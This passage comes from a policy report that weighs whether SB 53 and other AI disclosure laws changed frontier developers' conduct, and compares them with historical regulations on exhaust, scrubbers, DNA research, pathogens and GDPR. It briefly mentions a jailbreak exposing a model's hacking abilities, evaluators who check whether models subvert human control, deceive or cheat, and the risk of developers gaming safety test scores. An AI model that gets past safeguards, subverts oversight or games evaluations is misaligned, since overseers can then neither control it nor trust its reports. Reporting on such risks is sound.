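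Moving out of California would probably not exempt a developer from SB 53, which defines frontier developers by what they have trained. New York's act covers models that companies deploy in the state, wherever they trained them. To avoid both laws, a developer might have to stop serving some customers as well as move its offices.

The location of data centres is also poor evidence of whether AI law has moved research. xAI built its main training site in Memphis, and OpenAI began building a large one in Abilene, Texas, before Newsom signed SB 53. Companies need enormous amounts of electricity and land for these sites, so they have reasons unrelated to AI law to build outside California. Changes in where research staff work would be better evidence.

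### Training runs just below the threshold

A developer could avoid some duties by keeping a training run below 10^26 operations. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 80 trillion tokens, that gives:

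6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

This is 4% below the threshold, but SB 53 also counts the compute used for later reinforcement learning. If that added 10%, the total would be about 1.06 × 10^26, and the model would be covered.

If developers were avoiding the threshold, we would expect unusually many models just below it and unusually few just above. Economists call this pattern bunching and look for it in incomes around tax thresholds. The method needs accurate figures, and the leading developers seldom publish theirs. Outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, which would hide a cluster within a few per cent of the threshold.

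Developers also have fairly little incentive to stay below the threshold. A company that has already trained a model with more than 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer, so keeping its next model smaller would only spare it from publishing that model's release report. A newcomer with less than $500 million in revenue faces no fines.

Developers may also use less computing power for technical reasons. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less computing power to train than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that it could get more from additional training after the main run. Someone looking only at the totals might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was avoiding the law.

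### Publication and spending on safety

The leading laboratories were becoming more secretive well before these laws. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture and training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. A fall in publications during 2026 could therefore be part of an older trend.

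The subjects of the papers that companies stop publishing could help distinguish the effect of legal caution from that of competition. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so legal caution should mostly reduce papers about dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards. Competition should mostly reduce papers about methods that make models more capable. If companies published fewer papers about dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards from January 2026, while papers about methods continued on their earlier trend, the law would be a plausible cause.

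Competition seems to be a better explanation for a recent case of secrecy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. The public therefore learned something about Anthropic's internal research that SB 53 did not require the company to publish, but could not check most of METR's reasoning.

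Spending on safety is harder to track because SB 53 does not require developers to disclose it, and their own pledges are a poor substitute for disclosure. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that much, and OpenAI had by then disbanded it. California's proposed SB 27 would require companies to report how they divide their computing power.

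Funding for outside evaluation has grown. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. This shows that funders want more evaluation, but it doesn't show how much developers spend on safety or whether SB 53 influenced them.

### The federal orders of June 2026

In early June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). According to Just Security, a legal journal, the order disclaimed mandatory licensing and did not invoke a law that would have allowed it.

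Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, to the public that week. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the company disabled both models for every customer the day the order came. Anthropic said the directive did not specify the national security concern. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

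Officials had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. They apparently acted after Amazon reported a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that they feared would give unapproved users access to Fable's hacking abilities. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the controls on the company's response to the vulnerabilities. The Transformer article leaves open whether safety was the real motive, because the administration already had a bad relationship with Anthropic.

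The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the controls had also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. For 18 days, a federal order therefore limited which of the company's staff could use its best models, including for research.

OpenAI limited a release that month although no public order required it. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The restriction seems to have been short, since Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page dates the GPT-5.6 system card to 9 July. Stratfor warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Delays of two or three weeks are weak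 evidence for those effects, although a company that can't predict the next order may plan more cautiously.

The disclosure laws played no visible part in either decision. Another company seems to have raised the warning about Fable, and export law provided the power to act on it. SB 53 would not have let California stop either release, no matter how alarming the system card was.

The federal action could also affect companies' incentives far more than a state fine. A company that earned $5 billion a year from a model and had to withdraw it for 18 days could lose about $247 million in revenue ($5 billion × 18 ÷ 365), while the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The real loss might be smaller because some customers would switch to the company's older models. Still, any developer that tested more carefully after June had a strong reason to do so apart from state law.

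Federal pressure continued after the controls ended. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration's framework was "voluntary" in name only, and the administration reportedly finalised it in early August but did not publish it. If developers changed their testing to satisfy the framework, outsiders could easily credit the change to SB 53, because they can read its requirements but not the framework's.

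### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies had used outside evaluators for years. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations before release since GPT-4. The James Madison Institute notes that both companies have let the federal government test models before release since 2024. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), published before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI said it had given evaluators early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates.

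Outside evaluators gained deeper access to developers' models early in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored the models. SB 53 had just taken effect, but it only requires developers to describe their use of outside evaluators, not to give them access.

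In September 2026, Amodei promised to give evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The following month, Anthropic brought in six METR staff and gave them company equipment, workspace and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but it cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

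Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The agreements are narrower than Anthropic's with METR.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Staff or duration, where announced |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone could detect it | Six staff for four months |
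| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring systems | Not stated |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Not stated |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that such arrangements do not yet have standards and that it expects to deepen them.

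The agreements give evaluators some protection against pressure to publish only good news. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

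Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything", but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. SB 53 does not bind a company to pledges it makes outside its framework.

The timing suggests causes other than SB 53. The act had been in force for eight months when Amodei made his pledge, whereas the attack on Hugging Face had happened two months earlier. His two stated reasons were that attack and the speed at which AI was improving itself. He wrote that less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had been its own.

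Competition probably explains part of OpenAI's response, since Altman's pledge followed Anthropic's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes how competition for recruits can spread safety practices. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This account serves his interests because it presents Anthropic's commercial success as good for safety. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei proposed a slowdown when Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares.

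OpenAI links its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms as self-policing. The accord can't have caused the original pledges, which came more than two weeks earlier, but it gave both companies a further reason to carry them out.

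Laws that had not yet taken effect may have mattered more than SB 53. In July, Illinois had adopted mandatory audits starting in 2028, and in September Newsom ordered his agencies to study independent verification. A company that expects eventual outside inspection has good reason to choose its own evaluators beforehand and negotiate terms that legislators might copy. Amodei openly wants legislation, and in November he made embedded evaluators one of his five principles for it. California's proposed AB 1 would require embedded evaluators, again turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty if it passes.

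### Matching changes to causes

The table sets the main changes in conduct since SB 53 took effect beside their likely causes.

| Change | Most likely causes | Possible part of disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft reviews its framework yearly instead of every six months (February) | Disclosure laws, which the company cited | Direct |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos (April) | Alarm at its hacking ability | None visible |
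| OpenAI publishes a separate legal framework (May) | SB 53 and the EU's code | Direct |
| Anthropic withdraws two models, and OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 (June) | Federal orders and pressure | None visible |
| OpenAI pauses work on Astra (August) | Its voluntary policy, the Hugging Face attack and the model's abilities | Small at most |
| OpenAI isolates its test environments (August) | The attack, damage to its own systems, and possibly threats from attorneys general | Small at most |
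| Both companies admit evaluators (October and November) | The attack, rivalry, alarm at AI's progress, and the White House accord | Mostly through stricter laws they expected |

In this table, the disclosure laws directly affected documents and the schedule for reviewing them. The changes to research and releases followed incidents, federal action or the developers' own alarm. But the table includes only events that became public. If a company improved its monitoring because it had to send California a summary of the risks from using its models internally, the summary would be confidential and the company might never announce the improvement.

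A change can also have several causes, each sufficient on its own. OpenAI had several reasons to isolate its tests after the attack on Hugging Face, and removing any one of them might have changed nothing. A law can therefore give a company a reason to change without affecting what it does, at least until the other pressures fade.

California filed its lawsuit against OpenAI in mid-November, too recently to explain any of these changes, though fear of a lawsuit could have affected conduct earlier. If OpenAI changes its testing further in 2027, researchers will have to separate the effects of the lawsuit from those of New York's new act.

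### How to isolate the laws' effect

A natural way to study SB 53's effect is to compare companies just above its revenue threshold with companies just below it. The two groups should be alike in most ways except their legal duties, so a sharp difference in how much they test their models could be an effect of the law.

There are so few companies near the $500 million threshold that comparing those just above it with those just below is almost impossible to do reliably. Suppose the two companies just above it both test more thoroughly than the two just below. There are six ways to pick two companies from four, so if the law had no effect, chance alone could produce this result one time in six, or 17%. Researchers usually want that probability to be 5% or less. To reach 5%, or one in 20, they would need at least three companies on each side, and every covered company would have to test more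 thoroughly than every uncovered one.

Most of the covered companies earn far more than $500 million, so few are close enough to the threshold to compare with companies just below it. The largest also attract more attention from the White House. Smaller companies may copy the largest companies' safety practices, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it was.

Within a single company, a researcher could use tests for bias or small-scale fraud, which SB 53 does not cover, to estimate how much testing would have grown anyway:

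effect of the law = growth in tests on covered risks − growth in tests on other risks

If a company's tests of covered risks rose from 40 to 100 a year, and its other tests rose from 40 to 80, the law's estimated effect would be 60 − 40, or 20 more tests a year. A simple before-and-after comparison would put the effect at 60.

This design assumes that without the law both kinds of testing would have grown equally, which the events of 2026 make doubtful. The Hugging Face attack gave companies a reason apart from the law to test for hacking and loss of control, both of which SB 53 covers. The researcher could stop counting before July, or look only at biological weapons, which the attack did not involve. The baseline should come from before September 2025, since companies may have started preparing when Newsom signed the act. The researcher would also need dated test records from inside each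 company, which embedded evaluators might be able to collect.

New York's act offers a narrower but clearer test. From 1 January 2027, it will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. If typical reporting times fell from ten days to three from that date, the new deadline would be the obvious explanation. That would only show a change in reporting, though, and the confidential records might contain too few incidents to measure even that.

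Companies that grow past SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold could eventually provide better evidence of the law's effect on research. Because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a frontier developer that first exceeds the threshold in 2026 takes on the additional duties on 1 January 2027. Researchers could follow its testing, staffing and release decisions from about a year before that date to a year after. One such company would be only a case study, since fast-growing companies hire more safety staff anyway. But if several crossed the threshold in different years, researchers could compare those that had crossed with those that had not yet done so, and a single incident or federal order would be less likely to explain changes in all of them.

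## What earlier rules that required or forbade something did to invention

It is hard to isolate SB 53's effect on research so soon, but economists have studied older rules for decades, often using data on thousands of patents or products. Many of those rules required or forbade particular products or practices, whereas SB 53 mainly requires developers to provide information. Some of the older rules led engineers to work on problems they had neglected, and others reduced the amount of new work.

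### Car exhaust and the catalytic converter

In 1970 the US Congress required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburnt hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% by 1975, and nitrogen oxide emissions by the same amount by 1976. No carmaker yet had the technology to do this. The law set limits in grams per mile and let the companies choose how to meet them. They could not legally sell a model that failed, and faced fines of up to $10,000 a car. Lee, Veloso and colleagues, in *Forcing technological change*, call such laws "technology-forcing" because they set standards beyond what companies can usually achieve.

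Carmakers had met earlier, milder limits by adjusting their engines, and at first they tried to meet the stricter ones the same way. Eventually they adopted the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system whose metal coating helps turn pollutants into less harmful gases, because of the stricter limits. The law did not specify a technology, so companies tried several. Honda and Chrysler introduced new engine designs to meet interim limits for 1975, while Ford and General Motors developed different kinds of converter.

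Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, tested whether the law had prompted this work by collecting 2,098 patents on emission controls that companies had applied for between 1970 and 1998. Patenting rose sharply in the early 1970s, declined from the middle of the decade, and stayed below 50 patents a year until the late 1980s, when California and then Congress tightened the limits again.

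The study used the estimated cost of emission equipment per car to measure how strict the rules were. The equipment needed for the 90% reduction cost about $746 a car, and the limits that took effect in 1994 added about $97. Lee and colleagues compared each year's patents with the previous year's cost, and let the relationship differ between seven periods. Higher costs were associated with more patents only in 1970–73 and 1990–93, when Congress had just set much tougher limits. Between 1978 and 1981, after Congress had postponed its deadlines, the relationship was if anything negative.

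This regression is less convincing than the timing of the patents. The cost estimate is the same for every company in a given year, so the result for each period depends on only four or five cost values. The study also assumed that equipment costs did not change between 1970 and 1972, which leaves little variation in the years when it found the strongest effect.

The basic invention also came before the law. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, the chemical engineer Eugene Houdry began working on car exhaust in the early 1950s. Invention & Technology's *Doing The Impossible* describes how an engineer at the metals company Engelhard later developed a converter for forklift trucks. In a Californian test with leaded petrol, an experimental converter lasted only 12,000 miles, and the engineer doubted that drivers would pay $150 to replace one so often. The converter worked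 very well with unleaded petrol, but Engelhard's main customers were oil companies, and it did not want to press them to sell it. The 1970 law gave carmakers a reason to buy converters, and federal regulators then required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel.

Suppliers, which had no emission limits of their own, did much of the later work. Tao identifies Johnson Matthey, a precious metals company new to the car industry, as the key innovator, and Lee and colleagues found that suppliers' patents tracked the rules much as carmakers' did. By the 1980s, engineers were using computers to control combustion. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) concludes that regulation started this work, but that innovation then "gained a life of its own". The later patents therefore owe less to the law than the early ones do.

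Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, and other car executives had warned that the 90% target "could prevent continued production of automobiles". Congress postponed the full limits to 1980 and 1981 and loosened the one for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. But new cars can now remove more than 95% of all three pollutants. Lee and colleagues could not establish whether the companies funded these improvements by cutting other research.

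### Sulphur dioxide before and after 1990

Coal-fired power stations can remove sulphur dioxide from their exhaust with equipment called a scrubber. From 1971 new American plants had to keep emissions below a fixed rate, which they could do with scrubbers or cleaner coal. A 1979 standard required new plants to remove 70% to 90% of the sulphur dioxide, which in practice meant installing a scrubber. In 1990 Congress replaced this approach with a limit on total emissions and permits that plants could trade from 1995.

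Inventors filed fewer scrubber patents after 1990 than before, although economists had expected permit trading to encourage more invention because a plant that cut its emissions further could sell its spare permits. Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, used data on 180 scrubbers to examine whether the kind of invention had changed.

Popp's measure of the knowledge available in a given year adds up all earlier patents, weighted by age. New patents count for little because ideas take time to spread, and old ones count for less each year because they become obsolete. In the main version, a patent that is *s* years old has the weight:

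e^(−0.1*s*) × (1 − e^(−0.25(*s* + 1)))

A patent has its greatest effect after four years, when its weight is about 0.67 × 0.71, or 0.48. Popp estimated that, for patents from the 1990s, each full unit of knowledge added about 0.05 percentage points to the share of sulphur dioxide that a new scrubber removed. One patent therefore added about 0.05 × 0.48, or 0.024 points. Inventors obtained about 66 such patents a year, so a year's patents added about 1.6 points.

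| Effect of one patent after four years | Patents from before 1990 | Patents from the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sulphur dioxide that a new scrubber removes | +0.0003 points | +0.024 points |
| Yearly cost of running a scrubber | −$4,077 | −$6,445 |

Popp concluded that inventors had worked mainly on lowering costs under the old rules, and on both lowering costs and removing more pollution once plants could trade permits. Before then, a plant that had to remove 90% of its sulfur dioxide gained nothing by removing 95%. Of the scrubbers that plants installed under the 1979 standard, 44% were rated at exactly 90%, and only 17% were rated higher. Of the post-1990 scrubbers, 73% removed at least 95%.

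Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, dispute the idea that emissions trading was better for invention. They found that most of the improvement in scrubbers came before 1990. The best scrubbers removed 95% of sulfur dioxide by 1989, and the capital cost of a standard scrubber fell by half over about two decades. Inventors filed at most four relevant patents a year before 1970 and at least 76 a year afterwards.

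The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Popp's model controls separately for each set of rules, so if scrubbers improved because a standard required it, the improvement counts as an effect of the standard, not of the patents. Popp's data show removal rates rising during the 1970s and levelling off in the 1980s, when new plants had to reach 90%. The post-1990 group contains only 26 scrubbers, so the finding about trading is less secure than the finding that plants tended to stop at the legal minimum.

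Both sets of rules also discouraged some lines of research. Cleaning coal before burning it removed less than 30% of the sulphur, so it could not meet the 1979 standard, and patents on coal cleaning fell steeply. After 1990 many plants complied by switching to low-sulphur coal, which destroyed the expected market for a cheaper type of scrubber that used less water.

Taylor and colleagues also compared regulation with public research funding. Government spending explained only 4% of the variation in one set of patents, while new laws and one serious attempt to pass a law explained 39%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards regulation, because the researchers chose the years in which inventors were likely to be responding to each law. But Hounshell and co-authors found a similar pattern for nitrogen oxides from power stations. In Japan, Germany and the United States, innovation in controlling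 them began only once strict rules were in place.

Inventors sometimes responded before a law existed. Patents for controlling sulphur dioxide peaked in 1988, when Congress was considering stricter limits that it failed to pass, and experts told Taylor and colleagues that inventors had been preparing for those limits. This suggests that AI developers may also respond to laws they expect.

### A weakened bacterium for genetic engineering

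In the early 1970s biologists learned to insert genes from one organism into another. They usually put the genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut, and some biologists feared that an altered strain would escape and spread. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed that riskier experiments should use bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

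The guidelines banned some experiments and sorted the rest by risk. Some of the permitted experiments required specially weakened host bacteria. No more than one in 100 million of these bacteria could survive outside the laboratory carrying the inserted DNA. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their federal funding.

Roy Curtiss's group at the University of Alabama in Birmingham built a strain to meet this standard and named it chi-1776. They disabled genes that the bacterium needed to make part of its cell wall, so that it burst unless researchers supplied the missing ingredient. They also made it sensitive to bile so that it would die in the gut. The work took more than a year, much longer than Curtiss had expected. NIH approved the strain, and in 1977 a team in San Francisco used it to copy the rat insulin gene.

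This case has no comparison group, but the link between the rule and the invention is unusually direct. Chi-1776 grew slowly and was awkward to handle, so few researchers would have wanted it except to meet the NIH guidelines. After NIH began relaxing them in 1979, most researchers went back to hardier strains. However, Curtiss had begun work before the guidelines appeared, so the invention is partly due to the scientists' own agreement at Asilomar.

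The restrictions also influenced where and how researchers tried to make human insulin. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard took its experiment to a British military laboratory that had the high-security facilities the rules required for human genes. Genentech, a new biotechnology company, and its academic partners instead assembled the gene from chemicals. The guidelines restricted synthetic genes far less, and this team was the first to make human insulin in bacteria.

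### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by mail, which no American law forbade. From 1997 laboratories had to register before sending or receiving plague bacteria and other dangerous agents. After someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001, killing five people, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possessed these agents. It also barred some people from access, required background checks, and allowed officials to inspect laboratories.

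Several scientists warned that the rules would drive people out of the field. M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues tested this in 2010 by counting the papers published per million dollars of American funding. They compared research on anthrax and Ebola, which the rules covered, with research on the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which they did not cover. Morse (2015) reports the results in *Pathogen Security*.

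| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost per paper rose by a factor of 5.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for *Klebsiella*. If costs for anthrax and Ebola papers would otherwise have risen as much as for *Klebsiella* papers, the rules and anything else particular to those fields multiplied them by a further 3.7 for anthrax (5.7 ÷ 1.5, before rounding) and 1.5 for Ebola.

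The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* presented the fall in anthrax papers per dollar as an effect of the laws. Morse objects that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for, or the rising cost of laboratory animals and secure facilities. The objection is strong because the government greatly increased funding after the attacks, and vaccine testing usually produces fewer papers per dollar than basic research. Morse co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, so he is not a neutral judge of them.

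The difference between anthrax and Ebola doesn't show whether the rules raised the cost of anthrax research. Both came under the same rules, which suggests that something else raised it. But Ebola researchers already worked in the most secure laboratories, so the rules may have added less to their costs.

The best evidence that the rules used up research money is a survey from 2004 and 2005, in which about 40% of researchers working on the listed agents said they had spent research funds on security upgrades the rules required. Over 20% said the rules were affecting their collaborations.

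Dias and colleagues found that the field as a whole grew after 2002, with more papers, researchers and institutions, although new authors left at a higher rate than in *Klebsiella* research. Extra funding seems to have more than made up for any discouragement. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators thought the government should regulate these agents.

### GDPR and mobile apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts how companies use personal data and gives people rights to see, correct and delete it. Companies that break it can be fined up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

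*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It attributes the loss of about a third of the available apps to GDPR and finds that the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

They attribute this to the regulation raising costs and lowering revenue. For example, a developer might expect to spend €8,000 building an app and earn €10,000 from it. If compliance added €1,000 to the cost and limits on targeted advertising cut expected revenue by €1,500, the app would lose €500, so the developer would drop it.

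The loss to users could be large because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so useful apps could disappear along with the least useful ones. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total. Using an economic model, they estimated that GDPR would reduce the value consumers get from apps by 32% in the long run, before counting any benefit from better privacy.

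Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, then began its first large removal of outdated ones. The number of apps fell by 116,654 in one day in late March 2018, and by about half a million more by the end of April, before GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues used quarterly figures, so they could not separate April's losses from those in late May and June.

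The Oxford researchers also compared Google's store with Apple's, which GDPR covered too. The number of apps in Apple's store stayed almost constant in the months around May 2018 and fell by only about a tenth over the following quarters. Apple had always removed outdated apps, so it had fewer left to remove. But if GDPR had made a third of all apps unviable, Apple's store should have lost many more than it did.

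Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of GDPR's new requirements and costs. One in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Google's changes cannot explain these responses. The survey left out developers who had quit the business, so it may understate the effect. GDPR therefore probably prevented some new products, but the estimate that it removed a third of apps is likely much too high.

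GDPR may also have changed the kinds of apps developers made. Apps asked for less of users' private information after the law took effect, although this partly continued an earlier trend.

### The French threshold of 50 employees

A French company that reaches 50 employees takes on extra duties, such as setting up a works council and sharing profits with staff. These duties don't concern technology, but they make it more expensive for a small company to grow. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), the economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen asked whether the duties also discourage invention.

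In company records combined with patent data, the share of companies that innovated fell sharply just below 50 employees, the size at which extra legal duties began. When demand for their exports rose for reasons outside their control, most companies patented more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. A successful invention would probably have made them grow past 50 employees, so the extra duties worked like a tax on inventing.

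They used an economic model fitted to these data to estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by about 5%. This total depends on the model's assumptions, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for an effect near the threshold. The lost innovation was mostly small improvements. A company with a major invention can expect to grow far beyond 50 employees, so the extra duties have little effect on whether it pursues the invention.

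SB 53's revenue threshold could in theory have a similar effect, but a developer that stayed below it would give up a lot of growth to avoid fairly light duties.

### The Porter hypothesis

In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules could make companies more competitive, contrary to the usual view that such rules only added costs. He and Claas van der Linde developed the argument in 1995, saying that companies often overlook ways to save materials or energy and that a well-designed rule makes them look for these savings. If other countries later adopt similar rules, companies that have already solved the problem can sell their solutions abroad.

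Economists distinguish three versions of the Porter hypothesis, following Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer (1997). The weak version is that regulation prompts innovation in whatever it regulates. The narrow version is that rules do this better when they set a goal and leave the method open than when they prescribe a method. The strong version is that the resulting innovations save or earn companies more than the rules cost them.

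The cases of cars and scrubbers support the weak version. Broader studies are less consistent. Jaffe and Palmer found no link between companies' spending on pollution control and their patents, while Jean Lanjouw and Ashoka Mody (1996) found that the two rose and fell together, with a lag of about two years. Part of the difficulty is identifying the right patents. Taylor and colleagues calculated that the patent categories Lanjouw and Mody used for industrial air pollution missed almost 94% of the sulphur dioxide patents that Taylor's team had collected.

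Critics of the strong version ask why companies would need a law to make them do something profitable. Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney (1995) accepted that companies sometimes miss opportunities, but doubted that this happened often enough to cover the cost of regulation. They cited official figures in which the savings from pollution control were less than 2% of its cost.

Paul Lanoie and colleagues tested all three versions in *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (2011), using a survey of about 4,200 industrial sites in seven countries. They found strong support for the weak version, some for the narrow one and none for the strong one. Stricter policy was associated with more environmental research, but the benefits of that research did not cover the cost of the policy. Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson (2012) compared American factories under stricter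 and looser air quality rules and estimated that the stricter rules reduced the productivity of polluting factories by about 2.6%.

But Eli Berman and Linda Bui (2001) found that oil refineries around Los Angeles became more productive under some of the country's strictest air rules, while productivity fell at refineries elsewhere. The strong version therefore seems to be true of some industries but not in general.

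The car study gives Porter's idea only limited support. Lee and colleagues asked whether American companies had become more inventive relative to foreign ones, which would give them the advantage he predicted. After allowing for foreign companies' patents, they found a weak effect in the early 1970s and none in the 1990s. Even the early effect disappeared when they averaged costs over three years. More patents also don't necessarily mean more profit, and American carmakers went on to lose much of their home market to Japanese rivals.

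A rule can be worth having even if the strong version is false, because people benefit from cleaner air whether or not companies recover their costs. Similarly, an AI safety rule could redirect research without making developers richer, and developers would then have good reason to oppose it.

### What the redirecting rules had in common

The rules that most clearly redirected invention set a measurable target, a deadline and a penalty. The current AI laws have only some of these.

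| Rule | Measurable target | Deadline | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car standards of 1970 | 90% cut, with limits in grams per mile | 1975 and 1976, later postponed | No sale of failing models, and up to $10,000 a car |
| Sulphur dioxide standard of 1979 | Remove 70% to 90% | When a new plant starts operating | Up to $25,000 a day |
| DNA guidelines of 1976 | No more than one in 100 million bacteria survive | Before the experiment | Loss of federal funding |
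| California's SB 53 | None, except any the developer sets for itself | For publishing and reporting | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | None in numbers, but developers must assess and reduce serious risks | Duties in force since August 2025 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger |

SB 53's deadlines and penalties apply to documents, reports and promises, not to how safe a model is. A developer can set a measurable target by putting a number in its framework, but it can also remove the number, as xAI did in June 2026.

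The rules that slowed work also had deadlines and penalties, but invention could do little to reduce their burden. A better converter let a carmaker meet the emission limits more cheaply, while anthrax researchers needed a background check no matter how good their ideas were. GDPR falls somewhere in between, because a developer could avoid some of its costs by designing an app that collected less data. SB 53 is more like the pathogen rules, since a developer with a much safer model must still publish the same kinds of report. Its burden is probably much lighter, however, because it does not restrict who may work on a model or require official approval for an experiment.

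California's proposed SB 27 would give AI developers a measurable target through its cap on computing power, but a target for safety itself would be harder to write. California set up a standard driving test for measuring exhaust in the early 1960s, several years before its first emission limits took effect, so legislators could later write a number into law and know how to check it. AI researchers have no equally reliable way to measure whether a model would deceive its developers or escape their control. If a state set a passing score on one of today's tests, developers might work only towards that score, much as many power companies bought scrubbers that removed exactly 90% of the sulphur dioxide.

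## What earlier duties to disclose and report did to research

Rules such as the 1970 car standards required companies to reach a set result. SB 53 is more like laws that made scientists, inventors and companies disclose information but left the work itself up to them. Some of these laws are decades old, so researchers have had time to compare what people did with and without them.

### Registering clinical trials

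Researchers who test a heart drug usually measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and cholesterol. If they choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they can pick one that happened to improve. If a drug does nothing, each outcome still has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck under the usual statistical test. With ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%.

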